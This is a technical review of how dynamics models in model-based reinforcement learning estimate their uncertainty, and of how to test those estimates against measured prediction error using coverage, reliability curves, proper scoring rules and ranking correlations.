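# Testing the uncertainty estimates of dynamics models in model-based reinforcement learning

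## How agents learn and use a model's uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and the agent's action, and it chooses its actions partly or wholly from those predictions. Predictions require only computation, so the agent can learn with fewer real trials, which take time and can damage a machine. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that, on a simulated running robot, their model-based method needed an eighth of the data required by Soft Actor-Critic, a strong method without a model. But a learned model is always wrong somewhere, so many methods have the model estimate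 how wrong each prediction may be and use that estimate to guide the agent.

### Collecting data, fitting a model, choosing actions

Suppose an agent controls a motor at a pendulum's pivot and must swing the pendulum up from hanging and keep it upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the action is the torque the motor applies for the next fraction of a second. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is highest when the pendulum is upright and still. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The return is the total reward over a trial, usually with later rewards counting slightly less because each step multiplies their weight by a discount factor γ just below 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return.

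The agent starts without the equations of motion. In its first trial, it applies random torques and records the state, the torque and the next state at every step. It then fits a neural network to these records to predict the next state from the current state and torque. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next input state produces an imagined trajectory, called a rollout. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon.

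In PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the method of Chua and colleagues, a planner proposes many torque sequences at every time step, runs each through the model, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It applies only the first torque of that sequence, then plans again from the state the pendulum actually reaches. After each trial, the agent adds the new records to its data and refits the model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, instead train a policy inside the model. Their method, MBPO, branches short rollouts off states the agent has actually visited and trains the policy on the imagined steps, with 20 to 40 updates for each real step. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets a fixed dataset and no further trials, so it can't collect new data to correct the model.

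Both kinds of agent search the model for high reward, and such a search tends to find the places where the model overestimates reward. Suppose the pendulum's records contain no fast spins, and the network wrongly predicts that a hard push at high speed leaves the pendulum balanced. A planner will keep choosing that push. This is model exploitation, a policy's drift towards states where the model wrongly predicts high reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) reports what looks like model exploitation in policies trained offline inside a model with no safeguard against it. On three of four simulated robots, the real return could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. Model exploitation is not inevitable, though. Janner and colleagues found that a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real task were highly correlated on Hopper, a one-legged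 robot. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the return. They credit the short rollouts, which give a policy little room to exploit errors.

### How a network expresses its uncertainty

Most later work followed the design of Chua and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) still described it as the state of the art for models that learn from a system's physical state rather than camera images.

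Each network in the ensemble outputs two numbers for every component of the next state, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together define a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Training minimises, for each recorded next value s′, the sum

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ².

The first term is the squared error divided by the variance, so the network can reduce it by raising σ². The logarithm term increases with σ², and the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error at that input. Training therefore pushes the variance towards the average squared error on data like the training data, but the loss doesn't constrain the variance elsewhere. Chua and colleagues found that the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity at unfamiliar states, and they had to confine it to the range seen in training.

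To estimate uncertainty in unfamiliar states, they train five networks, each on its own resampling of the recorded steps, drawn with replacement. The five predicted means are nearly the same where data are plentiful but differ more where data are scarce, because each network extrapolates in its own way. The variance of the whole ensemble is the average of the five predicted variances plus the variance of the five means.

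In an invented example, five networks predict the pendulum's next angular velocity. At a familiar state, they predict means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, each with a variance of 0.04. The variance of the means is 0.004, so the total variance is 0.044 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. At a speed outside the records, the means are 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, −0.5 and 2.5. The variance of these means is 1.156. If the predicted variances stay at 0.04, the standard deviation rises to about 1.09, although the average prediction is still 1.0.

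Researchers usually interpret the average predicted variance in this sum as aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment that more data would not remove, such as gusts of wind on the pendulum. They interpret the spread of the means, or ensemble disagreement, as epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the environment's dynamics that more data could reduce.

### Errors that ensemble disagreement leaves out

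Models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction when none of them can represent the environment accurately. For example, gravity accelerates a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle. A linear model can match this near the hanging position but not over the full circle, however much data it learns from. Five linear models trained on ample data will learn almost the same wrong line, so their disagreement will be close to zero.

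Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, call this third source of error model inadequacy and show its effect on a toy curve, y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x, with 5,000 training points. Networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve, and their disagreement grew only outside the training range, as it should. Networks with a single hidden layer could not fit it everywhere, and their disagreement failed to indicate the errors inside the training range. Three related techniques for measuring epistemic uncertainty also failed. The predicted variance, σ², did indicate these errors, because a network lowers its loss by raising σ² wherever it errs, whatever the cause.

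They repeated the comparison during reinforcement learning on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a high bar, using an ensemble of 20 networks with four hidden units each. As training progressed and the networks' predictions converged, their disagreement correlated less with the true squared error, while their predicted variance correlated more. The sum of the two correlated with the error more strongly than either part throughout training. This result comes from one environment with deliberately undersized networks, and correlation doesn't measure whether an estimate is the right size. But their version of Acrobot has no randomness, so the predicted variance was not tracking aleatoric uncertainty. Predicted variance can be called aleatoric only if the network can fit the environment, an assumption Frauenknecht and colleagues state explicitly when they use disagreement as a stand-in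 for model error.

### What agents do with the estimate

A model's uncertainty estimates can be right in ranking, meaning that they are larger where the model's errors are larger, whatever the units, and in scale, meaning that they match the size of the errors. The uses below differ in whether they need the right ranking, the right scale, or both.

**Sampling possible futures.** For each torque sequence, PETS starts 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and spreads them over the five networks. Each particle moves forward by a random draw from its network's bell curve, and the sequence's score is the average reward over all particles. If a sequence takes the pendulum through speeds missing from the recorded data, the particles scatter, few of them end upright, and the score falls. In the comparison by Chua and colleagues, ensembles of networks with predicted variances earned the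 highest return on every task but the simplest, and single networks without uncertainty estimates earned the lowest. The scale of the uncertainty matters here, because particles that scatter twice as widely as real pendulums would give a wrong expected reward even if the ranking of states were perfect. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) shows this failure on a one-dimensional random walk, where rollouts from this type of ensemble systematically overstate the randomness as model errors accumulate.

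**Penalising reward.** Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy offline inside the model but replace the reward r by

r − λu,

where u is the estimated uncertainty of the step and λ a weight. The reasoning behind this uncertainty penalty runs as follows. A policy's return in the model differs from its real return because, at each imagined step, the model's next state may be worth more or less than the true one. That difference in worth is at most c times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states, where the constant c limits how much the value of states can vary. If u is at least as large as that distance at every state and action, subtracting λu with λ = γc cancels the worst case at every step, and the penalised return in the model can never exceed the real return. A policy that does well under the penalty must then do at least that well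 in reality.

The u that MOPO uses has no such guarantee, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls it the "max aleatory" estimator, an apt name because it doesn't depend on disagreement between the means. Users choose λ by hand, larger if u understates the error and smaller if u overstates it. The theory requires u to be an upper bound on the error, so its scale matters. In practice, u can be off by a constant factor, because tuning λ can correct for it. But ranking errors correctly is not enough. If u is half the error when the pendulum hangs and a tenth of it when it spins, no single λ suits both.

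*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses the penalty, in a version based on epistemic uncertainty, to train policies for real robots. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that the original version should yield only safe improvements if the uncertainty is well calibrated and λ is well tuned, but that in practice MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

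**Ending or shortening rollouts.** Kidambi and colleagues use a cut-off instead. Their method, MOReL, trains four networks and takes the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. For example, an imagined pendulum rollout would end on reaching a speed absent from the data. Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer penalty may have an advantage, because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Later work also uses cut-offs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its rule for truncating rollouts amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model, with plain termination in place of the large negative reward. A cut-off only sorts steps into acceptable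 and unacceptable, so the uncertainty estimates need to rank steps correctly, at least around the threshold. MOReL's theory also requires the estimates to have the right scale, because it defines a known state as one where the model's error is guaranteed to stay below a stated limit.

MACURA, the method of Frauenknecht and colleagues, ends rollouts early without the negative reward and derives its threshold from the uncertainty estimates themselves. It takes the 95th percentile of the uncertainties after the first step of many parallel rollouts, averages this over training, and multiplies it by a tuning factor. If every estimate doubled, the threshold would double too and the rollouts would stay the same, so the estimates only need to rank predictions correctly. A lower factor makes the method more cautious, but learning on a simulated humanoid became unstable when the factor was too low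 as well as when it was too high.

Other methods add up uncertainty over the course of a rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stops a rollout when either the current step's uncertainty or the running total passes a limit. Abbas and colleagues keep long rollouts but give them less weight as their summed variance grows. A sum is only meaningful if one unit of uncertainty means the same thing at every step, so the scale of the estimates matters again.

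An agent that wants to improve its model should try the torques whose outcomes it knows least about. Chua and colleagues point out that it must consider only epistemic uncertainty when choosing them, or it may keep returning to a gusty spot where the outcome is unpredictable but there is nothing to learn. Exploration therefore requires the model to rank torques correctly by epistemic uncertainty. A safety filter uses the same uncertainty estimates to rule torques out. It might forbid any torque for which the model predicts more than a 1% chance that the pendulum will exceed the speed its bearings can stand. The filter needs probabilities that are correct in scale, not just in rank, because if the true chance is 10% when the model predicts 1%, it allows torques that are too risky.

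All these designs assume that u is related to the model's error, but their designers have mostly judged that relation by the finished agent's return. Yu and colleagues came closer to a test than most. In a simulator they could compute the model's true error, so they used it as the penalty in place of u. On a task where a running robot must learn to jump, the average return was 3,819 with the true error, 4,017 with MOPO's own u, and −981 with no penalty, with enormous variation between runs. They took the small gap between the first two returns as a sign that their uncertainty estimate was successful. But u cannot match the true error better than the true error itself does, so the higher return with u must have another source, perhaps just chance. On another dataset, from the same robot running, MOPO scored 6,406 with its penalty and 6,409 without.

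Direct evaluation instead compares the model's uncertainty estimates with measured prediction errors, without using return. The correlations on Acrobot are one example. Frauenknecht and colleagues provide another, using a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. They map the model's error and its uncertainty over all angles and speeds, and the regions of low error and low uncertainty coincide. This comparison is visual and covers one model of a system with two state variables. Has anyone checked that u matches the error for the larger models and harder tasks in which agents now rely on it?

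## What published studies measure, and what task return leaves untested

Some researchers have tested dynamics models' uncertainty estimates directly, but their tests are scattered over papers that use different models, tasks and scores. Besides the Acrobot correlations and the pendulum maps, Malik and colleagues measured the effect of recalibrating a dynamics model, and Lu and colleagues compared several offline penalties with the model's true errors. Papers that introduce a new agent still usually report return as the main result. Comparisons of stated uncertainty with measured error tend to appear in an appendix or only as a plot.

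### From learning curves to a calibration score

Chua and colleagues mainly report learning curves and final returns. The curves plot the highest reward seen so far, averaged over ten experiments. They can never fall, so they do not show trials in which a bad prediction ruined the plan.

Two plots in Chua and colleagues' appendix come closer to a direct evaluation. One shows one-step predictions of the angular velocity of a pole on a moving cart, with bars extending two standard deviations on either side. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, about 95% of the true values should lie inside the bars. Chua and colleagues note that the bars are narrow where data are plentiful and wider at extreme values, but they don't count how many true values fall inside. The plotted points also come from the training data, where a network's errors are usually smaller than on new data.

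The other plot shows how well models from different stages of training on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, predict trajectories from many trials. It gives the mean squared error and the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to what happened. The negative log-likelihood depends on both the predicted mean and the predicted variance, so a model can improve its score by predicting the mean more accurately while its variances stay wrong.

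Chua and colleagues also added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the action range, and compared rewards. Ensembles with predicted variances got higher and more consistent rewards under noise than networks without them. One would expect this if the variances were about right, but it doesn't show how close they were. They could have tested aleatoric uncertainty directly by repeating one action from one state in the simulator and comparing the scatter of outcomes with the predicted variance.

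Other work assumes that the model is calibrated. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) aim to train an agent without it ever entering an unsafe state. They train a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and non-negative throughout a region the policy never leaves. To prove that the policy stays in this region, they require the function to be non-negative at every next state in the dynamics model's confidence region. The proof assumes a calibrated model, which they define as one whose confidence region contains the true next state for every state and action.

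Luo and Ma call obtaining such a model "a challenging open question" and instead use an ensemble, with the set of the networks' mean predictions as the region. This set contains only a few points. Because angles and speeds are continuous, the true next state will almost never equal one of them, so the set doesn't meet the definition even when the networks are very good. Luo and Ma acknowledge that it is a coarse approximation and that they offer no end-to-end guarantee.

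The agent still had no safety violations on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with four runs each, while all four competing methods had many. Luo and Ma also plot the largest distance between two networks' predictions, which shrinks as data accumulate, but they don't compare it with the prediction error. The absence of violations matters most to a user, but it can't show that the confidence region contains the true next state, because a region that misses it does no harm as long as the pole is far enough from falling. These tasks have two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma found it harder in larger state spaces to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated even on data like its training data.

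Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models*, report a calibration score as well as the squared error. They write the recent history of a simulated robot as strings of digits, give it to a Llama language model without further training, and treat the model's probabilities for the next number as a predicted distribution. The calibration score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between stated and observed cumulative frequencies, which is zero when calibration is perfect.

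In Benechehab and colleagues' results, averaged over five episodes from each of seven tasks, the most accurate method was not the best calibrated. With one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, predicting each state variable separately gave an error of 3.80 and a KS statistic of 0.53. Converting the state variables into uncorrelated combinations first gave 3.72 and 0.50. Including the actions in those combinations gave the best calibration, with a KS statistic of 0.45, but the largest error, 4.12. They attribute the extra error to having to predict the actions as well. An ordinary neural network that received the true actions had an error of 4.06 and a KS statistic of 0.55.

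The paper describes the language model's uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but these figures support only the claim that they are better calibrated than the alternatives, and the confidence intervals of the three Llama variants overlap. A gap of 0.45 means that a stated cumulative probability is off by 45 percentage points somewhere in the distribution. Part of that gap may come from small samples, since a KS statistic computed from few predictions is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

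### World-model benchmarks and the missing confidence score

A world model is a dynamics model that serves as a whole simulated environment. Many recent ones generate video, which can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, test for this with 335 recorded episodes in which robots or human hands pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. They give the world model the opening camera image and the recorded actions, then compare the video it generates with what really happened. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes fail, so a model that always shows a successful grasp will often be wrong.

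Four scores, each from 0 to 100, measure the physical outcome, the position of arms and objects over time, the appearance of the areas where contact happens, and the position of the arm across several camera views. When people compared pairs of videos, they preferred the one with the higher score in 88% to 93% of comparisons. The scores also reveal errors in videos where the motion looks smooth. Over full episodes on one robot, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73 for position but 60 for physical outcome. In one drawer-pulling example, the arm's path scored 81 and the outcome scored 0, because the drawer stayed open in the generated video but the real robot had closed it.

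None of the four scores uses the world model's own confidence. The position score's definition mentions "confidence", but this refers to how securely a separate image network matches points in the generated frame to points in the real one. The error margins on the results come from resampling the episodes, so they describe the precision of the benchmark. In the formal set-up, the model generates one rollout per episode. If that rollout shows a grasp succeeding when it failed in reality, the model's score drops by the same amount whether the grasp would have succeeded in half of its rollouts or in all of them.

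The recordings would suit a calibration test. An evaluator could generate twenty rollouts for each episode, count the share in which the fruit ends up in the gripper, and check whether this happens in about 90% of the recorded episodes where the share is 90%.

Other benchmarks also concentrate on fidelity or usefulness. According to *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), most of them emphasise short-term state prediction or visual quality. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of how useful a world model is for later decisions. *WorldModelGym*, from the AI company Reka, argues that people rarely test directly whether a model's trajectories are distributed like real ones, but its own measure is based on how well agents perform, which is close to return.

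| Work | Return | Prediction error | Ranking of error | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Main result | Squared error and likelihood for one robot, in the appendix | No score | Plotted bars, no count of coverage |
| Yu and colleagues | Main result | True error computed in a simulator, for use as a penalty | Judged through return | Theory assumes an upper bound on error; a heuristic replaces it |
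| Luo and Ma | Main result, with safety violations | No score in the main text | No score in the main text | Assumed; plot of the region's size |
| Benechehab and colleagues | Learning speed of an agent trained partly on model data | Squared error | Not in the comparison of language models | KS statistic |
| Duan and colleagues | None, because the actions are fixed | Four fidelity scores | Not among the four scores | Not among the four scores |

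*What five studies report.*

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, gives a similar impression. It divides the path from data to action into six stages and names one representative work for each kind of problem or remedy. For evaluation of the model itself, the data, state and dynamics stages share a single entry, the calibration method of Malik and colleagues, while the later stages each have their own. Other works may exist, since the survey names only one example per entry.

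Wang and colleagues separate evidence about the model from evidence about planning, behaviour and operation. A return or a count of accidents is evidence about behaviour. They imagine a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. An accident count would include the collision but wouldn't show which part had failed. A low prediction error wouldn't show that the robot was safe either, because they hold that safety can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

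### Why a tuned return cannot reveal scale

Return has a further limitation that better record-keeping would not cure. Take the penalised reward of Yu and colleagues, r − λu, where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ its weight. Multiply u by any positive number k at every state and action, and divide λ by k. The penalised reward becomes

r − (λ/k)(ku) = r − λu,

which is what it was before. If nothing else about the model changes, the training problem is identical, and so is the return the finished policy can earn. Anyone who tunes λ by trying values and keeping the best will reach the same best return with u as with ku, provided the search extends to the rescaled weight.

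Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed and u is exactly their standard deviation. An interval of 1.96u on either side of the prediction then contains the true value 95% of the time. A second model differs only in reporting a standard deviation one tenth as large everywhere, so its supposed 95% intervals contain the true value only about 16% of the time. With λ = 5 for the first model and λ = 50 for the second, every penalty is the same, and return does not distinguish the two agents.

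The theory behind the penalty fixes the value of λ. In one version, λ equals the discount factor γ times the largest possible reward, divided by 1 − γ. With a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If users kept that value, a u ten times too small would break the guarantee and might well lower the return. Tuning λ removes the only constraint on the scale of u.

In tasks that never end early, uncertainty estimates that are too high by the same amount everywhere can still lead to the same policy. Adding a constant b to every u lowers the penalised return of every policy by λb/(1 − γ), which does not change which policy is best.

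Task return also leaves the scale of u untested when u is used for a cut-off. If rollouts end when u exceeds a threshold τ, they end at the same steps when ku exceeds kτ. This equivalence is broader than the one for a penalty, because it holds for any transformation that preserves order. For example, squaring every u and the threshold doesn't change where rollouts end, as long as all the values are positive.

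These arguments apply to methods that use u as a penalty or a cut-off, but not to PETS, where the scale of the predicted variance affects the rollouts themselves. Tuning λ also can't correct a u that is wrong by different factors in different states.

### Return also moves when the uncertainty stays fixed

To choose a planner for PETS, Chua and colleagues compared two ways of searching for good actions on the half-cheetah, planning with the simulator itself instead of a learned model. Each method used 2,500 samples. One drew them all at random, while the cross-entropy method drew them in five rounds of 500 and used the best of each round to guide the next. The cross-entropy method earned significantly more reward. Since the simulator makes no prediction errors, the whole difference came from the search.

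Returns also depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Chua and colleagues found that planning too far ahead hurt models without uncertainty estimates, because their errors compounded, while methods that spread particles over an ensemble were less affected by long horizons. A model that earns higher returns at one horizon may therefore lose that advantage at another.

Replacing a single network with an ensemble doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate either, because it also changes the predictions. The squared error of an averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of its members, so an ensemble may plan better because its mean predictions are more accurate. One of Chua and colleagues' results is consistent with this explanation. The choice of model strongly affected return, but elaborate ways of carrying uncertainty through the plan brought only minor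 improvements over the alternatives, one of which ignored uncertainty during planning.

### The case for judging by return

Task return measures what users want, such as a robot that walks or a pendulum that stays up. It also weights errors by their effect on the task. A badly wrong uncertainty estimate at a speed the pendulum never reaches does not lower return, though a direct evaluation on arbitrary data might count it heavily. For some models there is little else to measure. Wang and colleagues describe a family of world models, including the game-playing system MuZero, that predict only what planning requires, such as rewards and values, and need not reproduce observations.

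The rescaling argument can also support judging estimates by return. If two estimates differ only in scale and lead to the same behaviour after tuning, an engineer who needs only that behaviour has no reason to prefer one of them. A cut-off may require only that the estimates rank uncertainty correctly, and a penalty only that they are in the right proportions. Whether better uncertainty scores produce better agents is an empirical question, which Kégl and colleagues have studied by comparing models on uncertainty scores and agent performance.

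But this defence depends on being able to tune λ. Choosing λ by return requires running candidate policies in the real environment, which offline learning is largely meant to avoid. Refitting the model on new data can also change the scale of u, and the old λ may then be wrong, with no sign of this until the return drops.

It also depends on using u for nothing else. Suppose the second model above, whose standard deviations are ten times too small, has been tuned to an excellent return on the pendulum, and an engineer reuses its estimates in a safety filter. The model predicts a speed 0.3 units below the bearings' limit, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This puts the limit three standard deviations away, so the filter calculates a risk of about 0.1% of exceeding it and allows the torque. The risk is actually about 38%, because the true standard deviation is 1.0.

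## Choosing scores that compare stated uncertainty with error

An evaluator could have caught the fault in that safety filter without running the agent, by testing the model on recorded transitions that it did not train on. For each transition, the evaluator compares the error e, which is the true next value minus the predicted mean μ, with the model's predicted standard deviation σ. A single transition is weak evidence about whether σ is right, because a prediction with a correct σ of 1 can miss by 0.1 or by 2. The scores below therefore summarise many transitions, though none of them detects every fault.

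With an ensemble, the evaluator must also choose which σ to test. The true next value includes the environment's noise, so a fair calibration test uses the ensemble's total standard deviation, which combines the predicted noise with the disagreement between members. Disagreement alone should underestimate the error wherever the environment is noisy.

### Coverage and the error-to-deviation ratio

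Coverage at k standard deviations is the fraction of transitions with |e| ≤ kσ, where e is the prediction error and σ is the model's stated standard deviation. If the errors are Gaussian and σ is right, coverage is about 68% at one deviation and 95% at two. Lower coverage means that σ is too small, and higher coverage means that it is too large. Coverage records only whether each error is within kσ, so at k = 2 an error of 3σ counts the same as an error of 300σ.

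Checking coverage at two standard deviations as well as one can reveal errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the ensemble disagreement of a published dynamics model for a four-legged robot. After Singh rescaled the disagreement to match Gaussian coverage at one standard deviation, coverage at two was 84% for predictions up to 100 steps ahead, compared with about 95% for a Gaussian.

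The error-to-deviation ratio is the mean of |e| divided by the mean of σ. Its target is not 1, because the average size of a Gaussian error is smaller than its standard deviation. Writing e = σz, where z follows the standard bell curve φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π), gives

mean |e| = 2σ ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 2σ/√(2π) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

For Gaussian errors, the mean absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so a ratio of 1 between the mean absolute error and the predicted standard deviation means that the predicted deviations should be about 25% larger. The ratio reflects the size of the prediction errors, but deviations that are too small in one region can cancel out others that are too large elsewhere.

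The same shortfall can look very different from one score to another. At one step, Singh found that the robot model's error was 8.3 times its disagreement. Multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 would have restored 68% coverage, while the mean squared error was 174 times what the disagreement implied. Squaring gives the largest errors more weight, and even the square root of 174 is about 13. Anyone who reports that uncertainty is "too small by a factor of" something should name the score. (Singh notes that the model's designers never claimed that their disagreement was a calibrated interval.)

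### Checking the whole predicted distribution

Coverage tests one or two intervals, but a probabilistic model predicts a whole distribution. To test the whole distribution, the evaluator computes F(x) for each prediction, where x is the true next value and F is the predicted cumulative distribution function. F(x) is the probability the model gave to values up to x. For a Gaussian prediction, it equals Φ(e/σ), where e is the true value minus the predicted mean, σ is the predicted standard deviation and Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

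The reliability curve plots this comparison. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose thresholds p₁ to pₘ and compute, for each pⱼ, the fraction p̂ⱼ of quantiles at or below it. A calibrated model gives a straight diagonal line. They summarise the departures from it as a calibration loss,

(p̂₁ − p₁)² + … + (p̂ₘ − pₘ)².

This loss is a sum over the thresholds, so it tends to grow as more are added, and two losses are comparable only if they use the same thresholds.

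The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which Benechehab and colleagues reported, is the largest gap between p̂ and p. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, compute it separately for each state variable and average the results. Neither summary shows in what way the predicted distributions are wrong, but a histogram of the quantiles usually does. A hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide, a U shape often indicates distributions that are too narrow, and a slope indicates bias (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*).

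*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* compares dynamics models on the one-legged Hopper. On data from a half-trained agent, a single network had a KS distance of 0.117, an ensemble of such networks had 0.233, and a third model, which predicts the state variables one after another, had 0.056. All three explained more than 99% of the variance in the next state, so a test of accuracy alone would hardly have separated them. The ensemble's histogram for the thigh angle had a hump in the middle, which means the ensemble was overstating its error. The suggested cause is that each network's predicted variance was already about right, and combining the networks added the variance of their means.

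A histogram can be even when the forecasts have faults that cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who assigns each task at random to one of three students. One always predicts too high, one always predicts too low, and the third always gives too wide a distribution. Every forecast is wrong, yet the pooled reliability curve departs from the diagonal by at most 0.0032.

### Calibrated predictions that carry no information

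A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the current state. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a state μ is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts that second distribution. Another forecaster knows only the long-run record and always predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 outcomes, both forecasters' 90% intervals covered about 90% of outcomes (90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the other), but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide and the other's were 4.65.

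A dynamics model of this kind would be useless for planning, because it would predict the same spread of next states for every torque and give a planner no reason to prefer one torque to another. Its predictions lack sharpness: they are wider than they need to be. Sharpness alone is not enough, since a model can state tiny standard deviations even when its errors are large. Gneiting and colleagues recommend seeking the sharpest predictions among those that are calibrated.

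### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a number based on the predicted distribution and the outcome. Here, lower scores are better. The rule is proper if no prediction has a lower expected score than the true distribution of outcomes, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Under a strictly proper rule, a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its uncertainty. Malik and colleagues point out that any proper score splits into a calibration term and a sharpness term, so two models may have equal scores even though one is better calibrated and the other is sharper.

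The squared error plus the predicted variance, (μ − x)² + σ², is an improper score, although it seems to penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that a forecaster can always lower it by stating σ = 0. Singh found the same score in the robot model's code, where the training loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted Gaussian, and the expected value of that loss equals this score. The individual networks' predicted standard deviations had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the error.

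**Log-likelihood.** The logarithmic score is −log p(x), where p is the predicted density. For a Gaussian this is

log σ + e²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π,

which is half the training loss of the probabilistic ensemble plus a constant. Averaged over the test set, it is the negative log-likelihood. It is strictly proper, but its value depends on the units. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians adds log(180/π), about 4.05, to every model's score, although the differences between models stay the same. Kégl and colleagues remove the units by dividing the model's typical likelihood, the exponential of its average log-likelihood, by that of a fixed Gaussian that ignores the state. A result of 1 means no improvement on that baseline.

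The squared term makes this score sensitive to a few large errors. One error of 20 stated standard deviations adds 200 to the total, enough to raise the average over 1,000 transitions by 0.2. Kégl and colleagues found that a few such errors dominated the score when test data differed from training data. They exclude points with a predicted density below 1.47 × 10⁻⁶, roughly the density of a standard normal distribution five standard deviations from its mean, and report the share of points excluded as the outlier rate. Because the threshold is a density, it also depends on units, so the state variables need a common scale.

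The outlier rate detects severe overconfidence and distribution shift, but it can't detect predicted standard deviations that are too large. In the Hopper comparison, the ensemble had the worst KS distance but an outlier rate of 0.01%, half that of the best-calibrated model.

**Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).** This score measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative function and a step at the true value x:

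CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the prediction. The first expectation is the average distance from the draws to the truth. The second offsets the cost of spreading the draws, so that stating too little spread does not pay. An evaluator can estimate both from samples, such as the particles of PETS. For a Gaussian prediction with z = e/σ, the score has the closed form

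σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

CRPS has the same units as the state variable. It equals the absolute error when a model predicts a single value without uncertainty, so it can be used to compare such a model with a probabilistic one. It is also less sensitive than log-likelihood to a few extreme errors.

Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer log-likelihood or CRPS. Log-likelihood depends only on the density at the exact outcome, and Gneiting and Raftery object that it gives no credit for high probability on nearby values. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that CRPS favours outcomes near the median of the prediction, however little probability the model gave them. For example, a model of a balanced pendulum that is about to fall might predict two narrow peaks, one on each side. Its prediction gets a slightly better CRPS if the pendulum stays upright, an outcome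 given almost no probability, than if it falls as predicted. The paper recommends always including log-likelihood. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, and if they conflict, the histogram is worth checking.

### Ranking scores

None of these scores directly measures whether larger stated uncertainty goes with larger error. For that, the evaluator correlates the uncertainty u with the size of the error, |e|. Pearson's correlation is

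r = cov(u, |e|) / (sd(u) · sd(|e|)),

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation over the test set. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation ranks the transitions by u and by |e| and applies the same formula to the ranks, so it is 1 whenever the order agrees. Multiplying every u by ten changes neither. Squaring every u leaves Spearman's correlation unchanged but usually alters Pearson's.

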